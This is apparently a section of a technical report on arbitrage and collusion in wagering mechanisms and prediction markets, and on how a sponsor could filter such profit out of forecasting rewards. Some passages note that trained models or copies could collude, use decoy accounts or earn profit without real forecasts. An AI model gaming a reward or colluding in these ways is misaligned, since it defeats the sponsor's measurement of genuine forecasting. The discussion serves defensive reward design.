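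Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, compare several designs on a further property, Pareto optimality, which means that no two participants could still profit from a side bet. Four of the designs use no randomness:

| Mechanism | Payouts sum to zero | Truth is the best report | No side bets left | No arbitrage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-score | Yes | Yes | No | No |
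| No-arbitrage | Organiser may profit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Double clinching auction | Yes | Yes, though others may tie | No | Yes |
| Parimutuel consensus | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Freeman and colleagues proved in 2017 that no rule without randomness can do all four of these things: leave no profitable side bets, make honest reporting a best strategy, give everyone a reason to take part, and never cost the organiser money.

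Chen, Liu and Wang avoid the impossibility result with a lottery. Each person receives tickets in proportion to what the weighted-score rule would have returned to them, and one winner takes all the wagers. They classify this as free of arbitrage because anyone can lose the draw. But the person who reports 0.5 in the example has a 35.3% chance of winning $3 for a $1 wager, whether or not the event happens, which is an average profit of 6 cents without a forecast. A sponsor who repeats the contest thousands of times, as in training, would still pay for the exploit.

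### Colluding experts

Experts can also profit by agreeing to all report their average, even under an ordinary scoring rule that pays each of them separately. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example with three experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Their honest reports earn a total score of 2.38 if it rains and 1.78 if it doesn't. If they all report the average, 60%, the totals are 2.52 and 1.92. The group gains 0.14 either way and can divide the gain so that everyone is better off.

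Chun and Shachter proved in 2011 that every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only reporting your true belief maximizes your expected reward) permits this for any group whose members don't completely agree. They doubted that any truthful payment rule could prevent it. The sponsor pays too much and can no longer tell which expert was accurate.

Chen and colleagues use "arbitrage" to mean a profit that one account can guarantee, while Chun and Shachter use it to mean an increase in a group's total, compared with honest reports, that leaves the group no worse off in any outcome. A rule can prevent the first and allow the second. Under no-arbitrage wagering, the three people in the earlier example lose 9 cents between them when they disagree and nothing when they all report 0.5, so they save 9 cents by agreeing to report 0.5. This contradicts Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*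 (2024), which describes no-arbitrage wagering as preventing collusion by the whole group. That description fits weighted-score wagering, where the group's total is always zero.

Neyman and Roughgarden proved that a payment rule can be strictly proper and also stop groups of any size from colluding for a sure gain. For m experts and n possible outcomes, the rule pays expert i

s(p_i) − (m − 1)² × s(average report of the others) + α × (probability that this average gave to the actual outcome).

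Here s is the quadratic score summed over all outcomes, so for a yes/no question the squared error counts twice. The constant α must be below zero or at least 2(m − 1)²n. The first two terms make a group's total depend only on the average of its members' reports. In the rain example, reports of 40%, 50% and 90% average 60%, so they earn the same total as three reports of 60% and the gain of 0.14 disappears. Because of the third term, any change to the group's average reduces its total in at least one outcome.

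Freeman and colleagues had obtained a weaker result in 2020. Their rule required every report to be at least ε away from 0% and 100%, and its payments grew exponentially in 1/ε.

The theorem covers only sure gains. Neyman's thesis gives a case where every expert is certain that an event will happen and α is just below zero. With three experts, each expects about 6 points more if they all report that it won't happen than if they all tell the truth. This isn't arbitrage under the definition, because they would lose heavily if the event didn't happen. Neyman calls it "expected arbitrage" and leaves open whether a proper rule can prevent it.

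The rule can also pay people with no opinion. With three experts, two outcomes and α = 16, if all three experts report 50%, each receives 6.5 points whatever happens. The sponsor can subtract a constant from the payments without weakening either guarantee. The factor (m − 1)², which is 81 with ten experts, is a harder problem when the rule is used as a reward. Most of the variation in an expert's payment then comes from other people's accuracy, so the payment would be a very noisy training signal.

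*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) proposes a simpler rule, which pairs experts at random and pays each one their own score minus their partner's. Each pair's payments add up to zero, so partners can't raise their total by colluding. Edwards presents this as an answer to Neyman and Roughgarden's open question, but the proof covers only collusion between partners.

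Suppose two of four experts believe 0.2 and 0.8 and agree to report 0.5. Two-thirds of the time, the draw pairs them with the other two experts, and under the simpler yes/no score used earlier, the agreement gains them 0.18 in total whatever the outcome. If the draw pairs them with each other, their total is zero with or without the agreement, so colluding never leaves them worse off. In a large group, colluders will rarely be paired with each other, so they can profit almost as much as under an ordinary scoring rule. Edwards's second design arranges the experts in a random ring and compares each with the one before. Colluders who aren't neighbours profit in the same way.

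Random pairing also brings back the exploit for a single account. If half of the possible partners report 0.2 and half report 0.8, someone who reports 0.5 gains 0.39 or loses 0.21, depending on the partner and the outcome. The average gain over the possible partners is 0.09 whether or not the event happens.

### One owner with several accounts

On an exchange, accounts under common control can inflate volume by trading with each other (wash trading). Under a scoring rule, they can coordinate their reports. Chen, Liu and Wang say that all the mechanisms they compare have "sybilproofness", which means that nobody gains by splitting a wager among fake accounts. Their definition assumes that all the fake accounts report the same forecast, so it doesn't rule out "decoys", accounts that report bad forecasts to help another account.

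Decoy accounts don't help their owner under weighted-score wagering. The owner's total is their combined wager times the difference between their accounts' average score and the pool's, and the decoys' bad reports lower the accounts' average. A similar rule with a different baseline can be vulnerable to decoys.

### Language models that choose their own wagers

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed such a relative, called WALLA, to combine predictions from several language models. Each model submits a prediction and a wager, and the wager determines how much weight the prediction gets in the combined forecast. A model receives

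w_i × (s_i − b − c·w_i),

where b is a baseline that depends only on the other models and c sets a charge on large wagers. If a model expects to beat the baseline by A, its best wager is A/(2c), or zero if A is negative. Under the weighted-score rule, by contrast, a model that expects to win should bet as much as it can.

Luo and colleagues prove that a baseline using the average of the others' scores (WALLA I) has normality but permits arbitrage, and that one using the score of the others' average prediction (WALLA II) prevents arbitrage but lacks normality. They describe this as a trade-off in known designs, which leaves open whether some other rule could have normality without permitting arbitrage.

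Their experiments used c = 0.5. Suppose the other two models report 0.2 and 0.8 with equal wagers. Under WALLA I, a model that reports 0.5 can then wager anything below 0.18 and be certain of a profit. The best wager is 0.09, which earns only about 0.004 because of the charge. Under WALLA II, a model that makes the same report can only lose the charge.

Someone who controls decoy accounts could earn more from WALLA I. Suppose nobody else wagers on a question. The main account reports 50% and wagers 0.25, and two decoys report 0% and 100% and wager 0.01 each. The main account scores 0.75 against a baseline of 0.5, and the decoys wager too little to lose much. The three accounts together gain about 0.026 in either outcome, at the operator's expense. With the same reports, they lose about 0.036 under WALLA II. Large wagers from outsiders would reduce the decoys' effect. The operator can't lose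 more than 0.5 in total on a question at these settings.

The experiments measured prediction quality. Luo and colleagues kept four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters frozen and trained a small network for each one to choose wagers from the model's internal activations. In one test, four copies of a medical model answered yes/no questions about biomedical research, and one randomly chosen copy received the relevant abstract. In another, four different models answered medical exam questions.

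| Method | Accuracy, one copy has the abstract | Accuracy, four different models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 71.7% | 76.5% |
| WALLA I | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| WALLA II | 86.7% | 81.0% |
| Centrally trained weights | 87.8% | 82.7% |

The copy with the abstract was right 87.6% of the time on its own, so the networks had evidently learned to bet when they had the abstract. On a synthetic forecasting task with four copies, WALLA I and WALLA II both reduced the divergence from the correct probabilities to 0.022, compared with 0.256 for equal weights. With twelve copies, the divergence rose to 0.126 for WALLA I and 0.132 for WALLA II, compared with 0.487 for equal weights.

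WALLA II's guarantee is narrow, but it holds whether a person or a trained network chooses the reports and wagers. For every possible set of these, each account has at least one outcome in which it doesn't gain. The experiments don't test whether agents would exploit WALLA I, because the frozen models couldn't learn to report the average. The networks also weren't very good at maximising profit. On a general-knowledge test, all four models had negative average payouts, two of them clearly below zero, although they could have avoided any loss by wagering zero. The similar accuracy of the two versions is therefore weak evidence that the arbitrage in WALLA I is harmless.

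The guarantee also covers only one account on one question. Luo and colleagues didn't test colluding models, and a developer who trained several copies of a model on their combined payout would directly reward collusion.

Even a single agent can earn steady income over many questions without an opinion on any of them. Suppose the combined forecast tends to be too cautious, so that events it puts at 60% happen 70% of the time. An agent that always reports 70% in these cases gains 0.01 per unit wagered on average, before any charge. After about 340 independent questions, its average gain is two standard errors above zero. The agent has found a real error in the combined forecast, but a sponsor who wants opinions about particular events could correct it with one adjustment.

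## Transaction records: detecting arbitrage within one platform

An exchange has no payment formula for a sponsor to fix, so a filter has to use records of who bought what and when. Polymarket is the best-studied case because its trades settle on Polygon, a public blockchain. Two research groups have used those records to estimate how much arbitrageurs earned in markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. One group estimated $39.6 million and the other $291,424.

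### Reading trades from the blockchain

Each completed trade has an entry listing the addresses involved, the shares traded and the money paid. Other entries record splits and merges of Yes/No pairs. An address is the closest thing to an account, but one person can control several.

Polymarket also publishes a live feed of its order book, but this is a poor substitute for transaction records. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* reports that the two sources agreed on whether the buyer or the seller initiated a trade only about 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Matched orders can also fail to settle, so a detector that relied on them could count a leg that the trader never received.

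### Grouping purchases within half an hour

Saguillo, Kiffer and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched 86 million executed orders in 17,218 yes/no contracts. About half of the contracts stood alone. The rest belonged to 1,578 multi-outcome markets, in which exactly one outcome can win. The detector examines each address separately:

1. It drops orders worth less than $2.
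2. It treats a split followed by a sale as a purchase. Someone who splits a dollar and sells the Yes share for 70 cents has in effect bought No for 30.
3. It groups the address's trades within 950 blocks. (A block is a batch of transactions, and Polygon adds one about every two seconds.)
4. It finds the outcome with the fewest shares, because that number limits how many complete sets the address holds. The profit is the guaranteed payout of those sets minus their cost.
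5. If the address skipped some unlikely outcomes, the detector estimates their prices and includes them in the calculation.

Saguillo and colleagues chose a matching window of 950 blocks because 75% of orders execute within it. The window lasts about half an hour, although the paper describes it as "approx. 1 hour". The paper also equates 5,000 blocks with 2.5 hours, which would make 950 blocks about 28 minutes, or 32 minutes at two seconds per block.

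| Strategy | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Buying Yes and No in one contract for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| Splitting a dollar and selling both shares for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
| Buying Yes shares across a multi-outcome market | $11.1 million |
| Buying No shares across a multi-outcome market | $17.3 million |
| Selling Yes or No shares across a multi-outcome market | $0.6 million |
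| Combining logically linked markets | $0.1 million |

These add up to slightly more than the published total of $39,587,585, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In a forum post about the study, *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets Strategies, Impact and Open Questions*, the researchers call their profit figures an upper bound because they assume that traders held their positions until settlement. A reader who tried to reproduce the multi-outcome results replied that the profit per dollar came out much lower, and asked whether all the trades in a window count as one opportunity or several. A sponsor would have to settle such details before using the rule so that forecasters could reproduce and check their deductions.

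### Converting No shares into cash

The trader in the earlier example pays $1.18 for No shares on A and B while others are bidding 22 cents for C. Polymarket lets the trader immediately exchange the two No shares for their equivalent, $1 and a Yes share in C. The trader can then sell the Yes share for 22 cents, making a 4-cent profit without waiting for the result.

Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* calls this operation conversion. In the simplest case, Polymarket exchanges one No share on A for one Yes share on every other outcome. Gebele and colleagues point out that Polymarket offers no way to reverse the exchange. Someone who buys Yes on every outcome for 95 cents must usually hold the set until settlement.

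The blockchain records every conversion, which is direct evidence that a trader used the equivalence. For each conversion, Gebele and colleagues look for the source of the No shares among the same address's purchases and splits in the previous five blocks, or about ten seconds. A batch of purchases must cover every outcome in the conversion. They then track the resulting Yes shares for 150 blocks, or about five minutes. They value the shares sold at their actual proceeds and the leftover shares at the estimated asking price. The profit is the cash released plus the value of the Yes shares, minus the cost of the No shares.

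Traders who never convert don't leave such an entry, so Gebele and colleagues also search for complete baskets, meaning an equal number of Yes shares, or of No shares, on every active outcome in an event. The address must have bought the whole basket within ten minutes, with the oldest available shares counted first.

The search covered 259 million trades in events listed by the end of 2025, plus a small sample from Polymarket's earlier automated market maker. Traders earned about $1.086 million from conversions and $32,283 from complete baskets. Only $205,531 of the conversion profit came from exchanging No shares on every outcome for cash. Most of the rest came from partial conversions, where profit depends on the value of the returned Yes shares. Some traders still held those shares after five minutes, so they still had a bet on the outcome, regardless of the price the detector assigned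 to the shares.

| | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and colleagues, conversions | Gebele and colleagues, baskets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Purchases by one address | A conversion on the blockchain | Shares on every active outcome |
| Matching window | About half an hour | About ten seconds | Ten minutes |
| Missing outcomes | Allowed, at an estimated price | All converted shares must match | Not allowed |
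| Yes/No pairs in one contract | Counted | Excluded | Excluded |
| Profit, April 2024 to April 2025 | $39.6 million | $291,424 with baskets | Included at left |

### Why the estimates differ

The $39.6 million includes $10.6 million from Yes/No pairs in a single contract, which Gebele and colleagues deliberately exclude. It's fairer to compare their $291,424 with the $29.0 million that Saguillo and colleagues found in multi-outcome markets, which is still about 100 times as much.

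A good reason to exclude the pairs is that a taker on Polymarket can't buy Yes and No at once for less than a dollar. Polymarket keeps one order book for each contract and displays it from both sides, so a bid of 40 cents for Yes also appears as an offer to sell No at 60 cents. The cheapest No share therefore costs a dollar minus the best bid for Yes, and buying both shares at once costs a dollar plus the gap between the best bid and the best offer for Yes.

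Gebele and colleagues tested this by recording the exchange's feed for a week in May 2026. They rebuilt both sides of the order books from 308,416,666 messages and found 20 mismatches. Each time, a single pair of entries disagreed while the rest of the book matched, so they attribute the mismatches to faults in the feed. A detector that relies on the feed without checking for such faults could flag them as arbitrage.

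Despite the test result, the $10.6 million is real, because those addresses did trade both sides at prices that locked in a profit. If the books worked the same way in 2024, the traders either bought the two shares at different moments or waited for others to accept their bids. A trader who buys Yes, sees its price rise and then buys No has profited from a forecast. One who bids 48 cents for Yes and 49 for No, and finds a seller for each, earns 3 cents by making a market. Saguillo and colleagues' detector counts both as arbitrage.

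In the most extreme reported case, an account bought Yes and No for under 2 cents each and made $58,983. One order book can't offer both prices at once, so either the price swung across almost its whole range between the purchases, or someone accepted bids far below what the shares were worth.

The difference in multi-outcome markets has several possible causes. Suppose someone buys No shares on A and B, waits a minute and converts them. The conversion comes after the ten-second limit and the purchases don't form a complete basket, so Gebele and colleagues count nothing. Saguillo and colleagues can count the same purchases if C is unlikely enough to leave out. They also assume that traders hold everything until settlement, whereas Gebele and colleagues use actual sale prices where they can. Gebele and colleagues attribute the gap to such differences in measurement, but neither paper reports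 how much each rule contributes. Someone could find out by starting with the half-hour rule and tightening one condition at a time on the same trades.

The distribution of profit suggests that the half-hour rule may also have caught many ordinary traders. Arbitrage favours fast, automated traders, so one would expect a few specialists to earn most of the profit. The top ten addresses in Saguillo and colleagues' study made $8.2 million, only about 21% of the total, whereas Gebele and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of conversion profit to ten addresses. This comparison is weak evidence because the studies cover different periods and strategies.

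### What each detector gets wrong

The stricter detectors' total for multi-outcome markets, $291,424, is about 1% of the $29.0 million estimate. The difference could be false positives in the larger figure, arbitrage that the stricter detectors missed, or both. The true total is probably between the two figures, but the records aren't enough to determine where.

With a half-hour window, the detector can easily flag a forecaster who closes a position after news. Saguillo and colleagues' data includes a contract on whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 2024. Yes traded above 90 cents for most of the time the contract was open, then collapsed in early December when rebels took Damascus. If a trader bought No at 10 cents and then bought Yes at 60 cents twenty minutes later as reports came in, the detector would remove the whole 30-cent profit. Saguillo and colleagues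 found that arbitrage tends to appear when a market is uncertain, which is also when forecasters make trades like this.

Allowing missing outcomes causes a different mistake. Suppose a race has five candidates, and a trader buys Yes on three of them for 94 cents in total. Yes shares on the other two cost 3 and 4 cents, so a complete set would cost $1.01. But the method for estimating prices assigns zero to any share that hasn't traded for 5,000 blocks. If neither of the other two has traded in that time, the detector records a 6-cent arbitrage, although the trader loses everything if either of those candidates wins. This mainly affects the $11.1 million from buying Yes. Leaving out an outcome is safer with No shares, because No on A and No on B together always pay at least a dollar.

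The half-hour rule also misses arbitrage whose legs are more than half an hour apart or are spread across several addresses with the same owner. It excludes orders under $2, which made up at least a quarter of all orders.

Gebele and colleagues' conversion detector is less likely to mistake a closed forecast for arbitrage, because ten seconds leaves little time for news. But it can still overstate a forecaster's arbitrage profit. Suppose someone thinks C will win and obtains a share by buying No on A and B for $1.18 and converting them. The conversion returns $1, so the share costs 18 cents. If the asking price for C is 24 cents, the detector records a 6-cent profit. A trader with no opinion could have sold the share for only 22 cents, making 4 cents, so the detector overstates the arbitrage profit by 2 cents.

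The conversion detector's false negatives are probably more serious. Conversions with at least one maker order are more common than those using only taker orders, and a maker's order can wait a long time for a seller. If one leg fills a minute before the other, the purchases may fall outside the ten-second window. Polymarket also now runs two conversion systems, one of them for newer markets, so a detector that covers only the older system will miss some conversions.

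A detector needs a reliable list of outcomes to recognize a complete basket. Polymarket can add candidates to some markets after trading has started. "Other" covers a candidate only until Polymarket names them. A trader who bought Yes on every named candidate and on "Other" can therefore lose everything if a candidate named later wins, even if the detector counted the basket as complete.

Stretching the window to an hour would catch patient traders who spread out their purchases, but also many more forecasters who closed positions after news. In April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues timed 624 episodes in which prices within an event were inconsistent after fees, and 366 of them lasted at least 50 minutes. If a whole basket stays cheap for that long, a trader can buy half of it, wait eleven minutes and buy the rest. The right window also changes over time. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026)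 cites a study of an election market in which arbitrage opportunities lasted hours at first, but under a minute as trading matured.

A filter that ignored gains below a dollar would also let most conversions through. The median profit on a conversion was about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents through late 2024 and 2025, and about 8 cents in early 2026.

Neither group reports an error rate, because transaction records don't show why a trader bought, and nobody has a labelled set of Polymarket trades to test against. Reviewers could check a sample of the flagged trades, but that would measure only false positives. The false negatives are scattered among millions of unflagged trades. A sponsor with its own training environment could create labelled trades by adding scripted accounts, some trading only on arbitrage and others only on forecasts. It could then count both kinds of error, at least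 for the strategies it scripted.

### Adding the order book

Trade records show what someone bought but not what else was on offer at that moment. Without those offers, the payoff test described earlier can't distinguish a simultaneous arbitrage from a position taken on a forecast and closed later. Yang (2026) explains in *An Empirical Analysis of Arbitrage and Insider Trading on Polymarket NBA Markets* that snapshots of the order book also show how long an opportunity lasted and whether anyone could have used it.

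In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) applied this approach to 173 professional basketball games over one month. They collected more than 75 million snapshots from 3,042 markets and looked for Yes/No pairs that a trader could buy for less than a dollar or sell for more. To avoid false signals, they used only the best bid and offer, required at least $10 of available orders and counted each mirrored opportunity once. They also merged updates that arrived within half a second of each other, because comparing a new price with an old one can make it look as if there was an arbitrage when there wasn't.

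The search initially found 37 episodes. Thirty of them came after a game had ended and market makers had withdrawn, and the researchers judged that the remaining orders were impossible to trade against. That left seven episodes in 3,042 markets. With at most $100 invested in each, they were worth $210 in total.

Even those seven may be errors, because a mirrored order book shouldn't produce any. Cheng and colleagues argue that the episodes were real because each lasted several seconds, with a median of 3.6. But they measured duration as the time until the next snapshot, and they checked each market only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so a fault lasting a millisecond would also have been recorded as lasting several seconds. The true number could also be higher, because snapshots miss any opportunity that opens and closes between them. Still, both this study and the test of 308 million messages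 suggest that instant Yes/No arbitrage is too rare to be a priority when designing a filter.

Order books alone don't show which account earned a profit. Gebele and colleagues couldn't combine them with trade records, because detailed historical order books were available only from April 2026 and their trade records cover earlier events. A sponsor that runs its own contest can avoid this limitation by saving the order book each time a forecaster trades.

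### Seventy-five conversions in seven minutes

Gebele and colleagues excluded 75 conversions from their totals. Three addresses made them between 22:07 and 22:14 UTC on 12 December 2025, for an estimated profit of $381,748, or about $5,090 per conversion. A typical conversion at the time earned 20 cents. Including the 75 would have raised the total conversion profit by 35%, but it wouldn't have affected the comparison with Saguillo and colleagues, whose data end in April 2025.

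The addresses invested very little for such a large return, and prices were close to 50 cents immediately before and after. The researchers suspect that someone briefly filled thin or empty order books with artificial orders so that related addresses could trade against them. The profit would then be a transfer between accounts. They infer this from the pattern of trades, since the blockchain doesn't show who owns an address.

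Excluding these trades makes sense in a study of competitive arbitrage, but a reward filter that copied the exclusion would leave their profits in the reward, because it removes only what it classifies as arbitrage. If the suspicion is correct, another account lost what these three gained. An owner could repeat the transfer whenever a sponsor rewards the winning account and ignores the losing one.

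A high return alone doesn't identify such transfers, because a correct bet at 2 cents pays fifty times its cost. But that bet risks the whole stake, whereas the conversions made nearly all their profit from the exchange of shares itself. A filter could hold back unusually large profits from conversions until someone has examined the other side of the trades. Gebele and colleagues report that their conclusions didn't change when they replaced the list of addresses with thresholds for the return and the source of the profit.

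### Finding logically linked markets

Arbitrage can also combine contracts that the exchange lists separately. For example, "the home team wins by at least two points" can pay only if "the home team wins" also pays. Someone who buys Yes on "the home team wins" and No on the other contract always receives at least a dollar, and receives two if the team wins by exactly one point.

Cheng and colleagues found 290 opportunities of this kind in the same month of basketball, mostly near the end of games. None of the positions paid two dollars. With at most $100 invested in each, the opportunities were worth $559.59 in total, and in 77% of cases there weren't enough shares on offer to spend the full $100.

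Basketball contracts follow a template, so a programmer can write down how they relate, but this is harder for election contracts. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to look for links among 305 political markets that ended on US election day in 2024, which form 46,360 pairs.

For each pair of markets, the researchers gave the model the questions from both and asked it to list every combination of true and false answers that could occur. If the list left out some combinations of results from the two markets, the markets might depend on each other. The model made mistakes when there were many questions, so the researchers kept the four most heavily traded outcomes in each market and combined the others into one. They had first tried the method on 128 individual markets with known answers, and the model got 101 right.

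| Stage | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 46,360 |
| No usable output or an inconsistent one | 4,727 |
| Model called them independent | 40,057 |
| Model called them dependent | 1,576 |
| Automatic checker flagged them as possible arbitrage | 374 |
| Passed manual review | 13 |

For each pair of markets, the checker looked for a group of outcomes in one and a group in the other that must pay the same total. Of the 374 pairs it flagged, 13 were genuine, a precision of 3.5%. Many of the errors involved markets that merely influence each other, such as a swing state and the presidency. In others, the model confused the popular vote with the electoral vote, or the Senate with the House.

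Even the 13 approved pairs may include a mistake. One pairs a market on which party wins New York with a market on whether the state moves to the right. A Republican victory would have implied a move to the right, but the state could also move right and still vote Democratic, as it did in 2024. The paper's breakdown is also inconsistent. It lists only 4 flagged pairs in which both markets have several outcomes, yet 11 of the 13 approved pairs are of that type. The totals might still be correct, but the 3.5% depends on them.

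The method's recall, the share of genuine links it found, is unknown because Saguillo and colleagues report manually reviewing only the 374 flagged pairs. If one in a thousand of the other 45,986 pairs were genuine, the method would have missed about 46 links and found 13, for a recall of 22%. Reviewing a random sample might not settle the matter, since finding no links in 3,000 unflagged pairs would still leave a rate of one in a thousand plausible.

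*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) makes the same distinction for a language model that labels news sentences. Human review of the model's positive labels could measure only precision, so the researchers assessed recall on a separate, hand-built set of examples. A similar set of known links would give a designer a rough idea of what a market detector misses.

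Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets with the same topic and end date, so their search excluded links between other markets. Their checker also requires the two groups of outcomes to be equivalent, so it wouldn't catch a one-way relation, such as a win by two points implying a win. The linear programme described earlier handles one-way relations, but someone has to supply them.

The missing links may not have mattered much that year. Saguillo and colleagues found $95,157 of profit from linked markets, about 0.2% of the total profit they found. They report that traders exploited five pairs but list only four. An automated trader trained on profit might search for links much more thoroughly than people did in 2024.

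A newer system by Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu covers far more markets. They have extended the data from their 2025 paper, *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets*, to September 2026, and they use the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the questions and settlement rules of Kalshi contracts. This produced 5,667 proposed links between contracts over eight months of listings, each with a written reason. Some links are strict implications. For example, if the Senate removes a president from office, a contract on the president leaving early must also pay. Others connect events that only tend to occur together.

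Capponi and colleagues tested the links against prices instead of using human reviewers. Over three-hour intervals, the correlation between price changes was 0.071 higher for linked contracts than for similar unlinked ones, after allowing for links that predict opposite movements. This suggests the model found real relationships, but a correlation doesn't show that one contract guarantees another's payout. A filter that treated every proposed link as arbitrage would penalise people who had merely made two related forecasts.

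Recall is unknown here too. The model receives at most ten contracts at a time, so it never compares many possible pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that genuine links may remain among the pairs it didn't select. They suggest having people rate the links without knowing where they came from. Until someone does this, a sponsor could have reviewers check the model's proposed links, and deduct profit only where the settlement rules guarantee the payout.

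## Price comparisons: gaps between platforms and nearly certain contracts

The trader in the opening example made $40 from a price gap between two exchanges. A filter has to compare contracts and prices across platforms to remove such income. A related problem is that traders can earn a small return for waiting by buying contracts that trade just below a dollar when nobody doubts the outcome.

### Pairing contracts on different platforms

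If a filter has a trader's records from both exchanges, it can look for opposite holdings in contracts on the same event and compare their combined cost with the $1 payout. The exchanges share no catalogue of events, so someone must decide which contracts match and which sides are opposites. Kalshi listed a contract on Ali Khamenei being out as Iran's supreme leader, while the exchange Gemini listed contracts on him remaining in office, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. Buying Yes on both is roughly a hedge, but a filter that looks only for a Yes paired with a No would miss it.

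Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched 102,275 events on ten platforms, using data up to August 2025 and leaving out sport. (Both also worked on the study of Polymarket conversions.) Comparing every event with every other would have meant billions of pairs, so they narrowed the field in stages:

1. They kept pairs on different platforms that fell into the same subject category and were open at the same time.
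2. They turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and kept each event's 20 nearest neighbours.
3. A language model discarded implausible pairs. In a second pass it compared the settlement terms of the rest, to find contracts that always pay together (equivalent) and contracts that pay only if another one does (a subset).

About 6% of the events had a link to another platform. The links formed 1,501 groups of equivalent contracts and 1,645 groups with a subset relation. Linked events usually stayed open for several weeks, whereas the median market lasted about a day.

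Gebele and Matthes report a false positive rate below 2%, based on a human reviewer's labels for two samples of 1,000 pairs, but they don't define the rate. Comparing each event with 20 neighbours takes about two million comparisons, so a 2% rate would mean about 41,000 false matches, about three times the 13,130 equivalent and subset relations they found. The rate therefore probably applies to a later stage, perhaps as the share of accepted matches that were wrong. They also report that the 20 neighbours included 99.9% of verified links, but that figure excludes any genuine link that the language model rejected.

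### How large the gaps are and how long they last

Seven of the platforms had usable price histories. Among the 1,000 most heavily traded links, the typical gap was 2–4% after fees and spreads, even where trading was busiest. Many equivalent pairs offered a profit for nearly the whole time both contracts were open, because the event's price was consistently higher on one platform. Other pairs were almost never profitable, often because fees cancelled out the price difference.

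Some of those costs have since risen. Gebele and Matthes assumed that trading on Polymarket's order book was free, but a taker now pays about 1 cent per share on a 50-cent political contract. Their cost estimates also don't include the effect of a large order on the price.

They simulated a trader who always bought the equivalent pair with the highest annualised return and held it until settlement. Starting in 2022, the trader made 1,219% in 800 days from only 15 trades, or about 19% per trade. A real trader would probably have earned less, because the strategy selects the widest gaps, where stale prices and false matches are most likely.

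When a price gap lasts for weeks, a trader can wait until a short matching window has closed before buying the second contract. The filter can still catch the hedge by revaluing the first contract just before the second purchase and checking whether the two together still cost less than a dollar.

### Why matching words can pay differently

Gebele and Matthes wrote their instructions to measure how often platforms duplicate each other's markets. They told the language model to give contracts the "benefit of the doubt" where details were missing and to ignore contrived edge cases. A filter that deducts guaranteed profit needs stricter instructions, because edge cases are where the guarantee fails. Both their model and their human reviewer accepted the first pair in this table.

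| Question | Kalshi | Polymarket | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest temperature in New York | Central Park station | LaGuardia Airport station | Data source |
| US government shutdown, late 2024 | No | Yes | A deadline clarified late |
| New Federal Reserve chair, May 2026 | Yes | No | Confirmation versus departure |
| Cardi B performing at the 2026 Super Bowl | 26 cents to Yes, 74 to No | Yes | Who decides, and on what evidence |
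| Khamenei out as supreme leader, 2026 | 39.5 cents to Yes | Yes | Kalshi's clause on death |

The platforms also differ in who decides how a contract settles. Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, explains that Kalshi's own staff decide, using sources named in each contract. On Polymarket's international version, anyone can post a $750 bond and propose an outcome, which stands if nobody challenges it within two hours. After a second challenge, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote. Polymarket's US version leaves the decision to its staff, so a matcher needs to distinguish between the two versions.

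Kalshi's rules let it settle an unresolvable contract at the last traded price. CBS News reported that it did so after Cardi B danced in the halftime show and it was unclear whether she sang. Under Polymarket's terms, a cancelled show would have settled No. Kalshi's Khamenei contract had a special clause that a filter could have found in advance. According to the terms InGame quotes, if he died, the payout would be based on the last price before his death. The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* gives that price as 39.5%.

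Comparing the two texts before trading began would not have been enough for the shutdown contract. Monad's *Why Prediction Markets Are Broken (And How to Fix Them)*, a blockchain company's account of the dispute, describes a Polymarket contract that ran until 31 December 2024. On the evening of 20 December, Polymarket posted a banner saying the contract would settle Yes unless President Biden signed a funding bill by midnight. The price of Yes jumped from about 20 to 98 cents. The Senate passed the bill at 12:38 a.m. and Biden signed it that morning, so there was no shutdown, but the contract still settled Yes. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) treats such rules as versioned records. A filter should do the same by saving both texts at the time of each trade.

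It's hard to say how often matched contracts settle differently. Gebele and Matthes compared outcomes where they could and report that only the New York temperature contracts settled differently. But the shutdown contracts fall within their period, so either their method didn't match them or the check missed them. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) counts disputes in 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or 0.31%. Shepstone puts the share of Polymarket contracts that go to a vote at about 1.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figure. Neither figure measures how often platforms settle differently, because two platforms can settle a dispute the same way or pay differently without any dispute.

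### A hedged pair that can lose both legs

In 2025, Polymarket put the chance of a US national Bitcoin reserve that year at 51%, while Kalshi put it at 37%. Monad's *Prediction Markets Cannot Agree on the Truth* uses these prices to show how an apparent arbitrage can fail. A trader who bought 1,000 Yes shares on Kalshi at 37 cents and 1,000 No shares on Polymarket at 49 cents would pay $860 before fees.

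| Kalshi settles | Polymarket settles | Payout | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $1,000 | +$140 |
| No | No | $1,000 | +$140 |
| Yes | No | $2,000 | +$1,140 |
| No | Yes | $0 | −$860 |

Polymarket's contract required only that the government hold some bitcoin during 2025. Kalshi's required a designated national reserve, confirmed by the White House or the *New York Times*. If the government had bought ten bitcoins without designating a reserve, the trader would have lost on both contracts.

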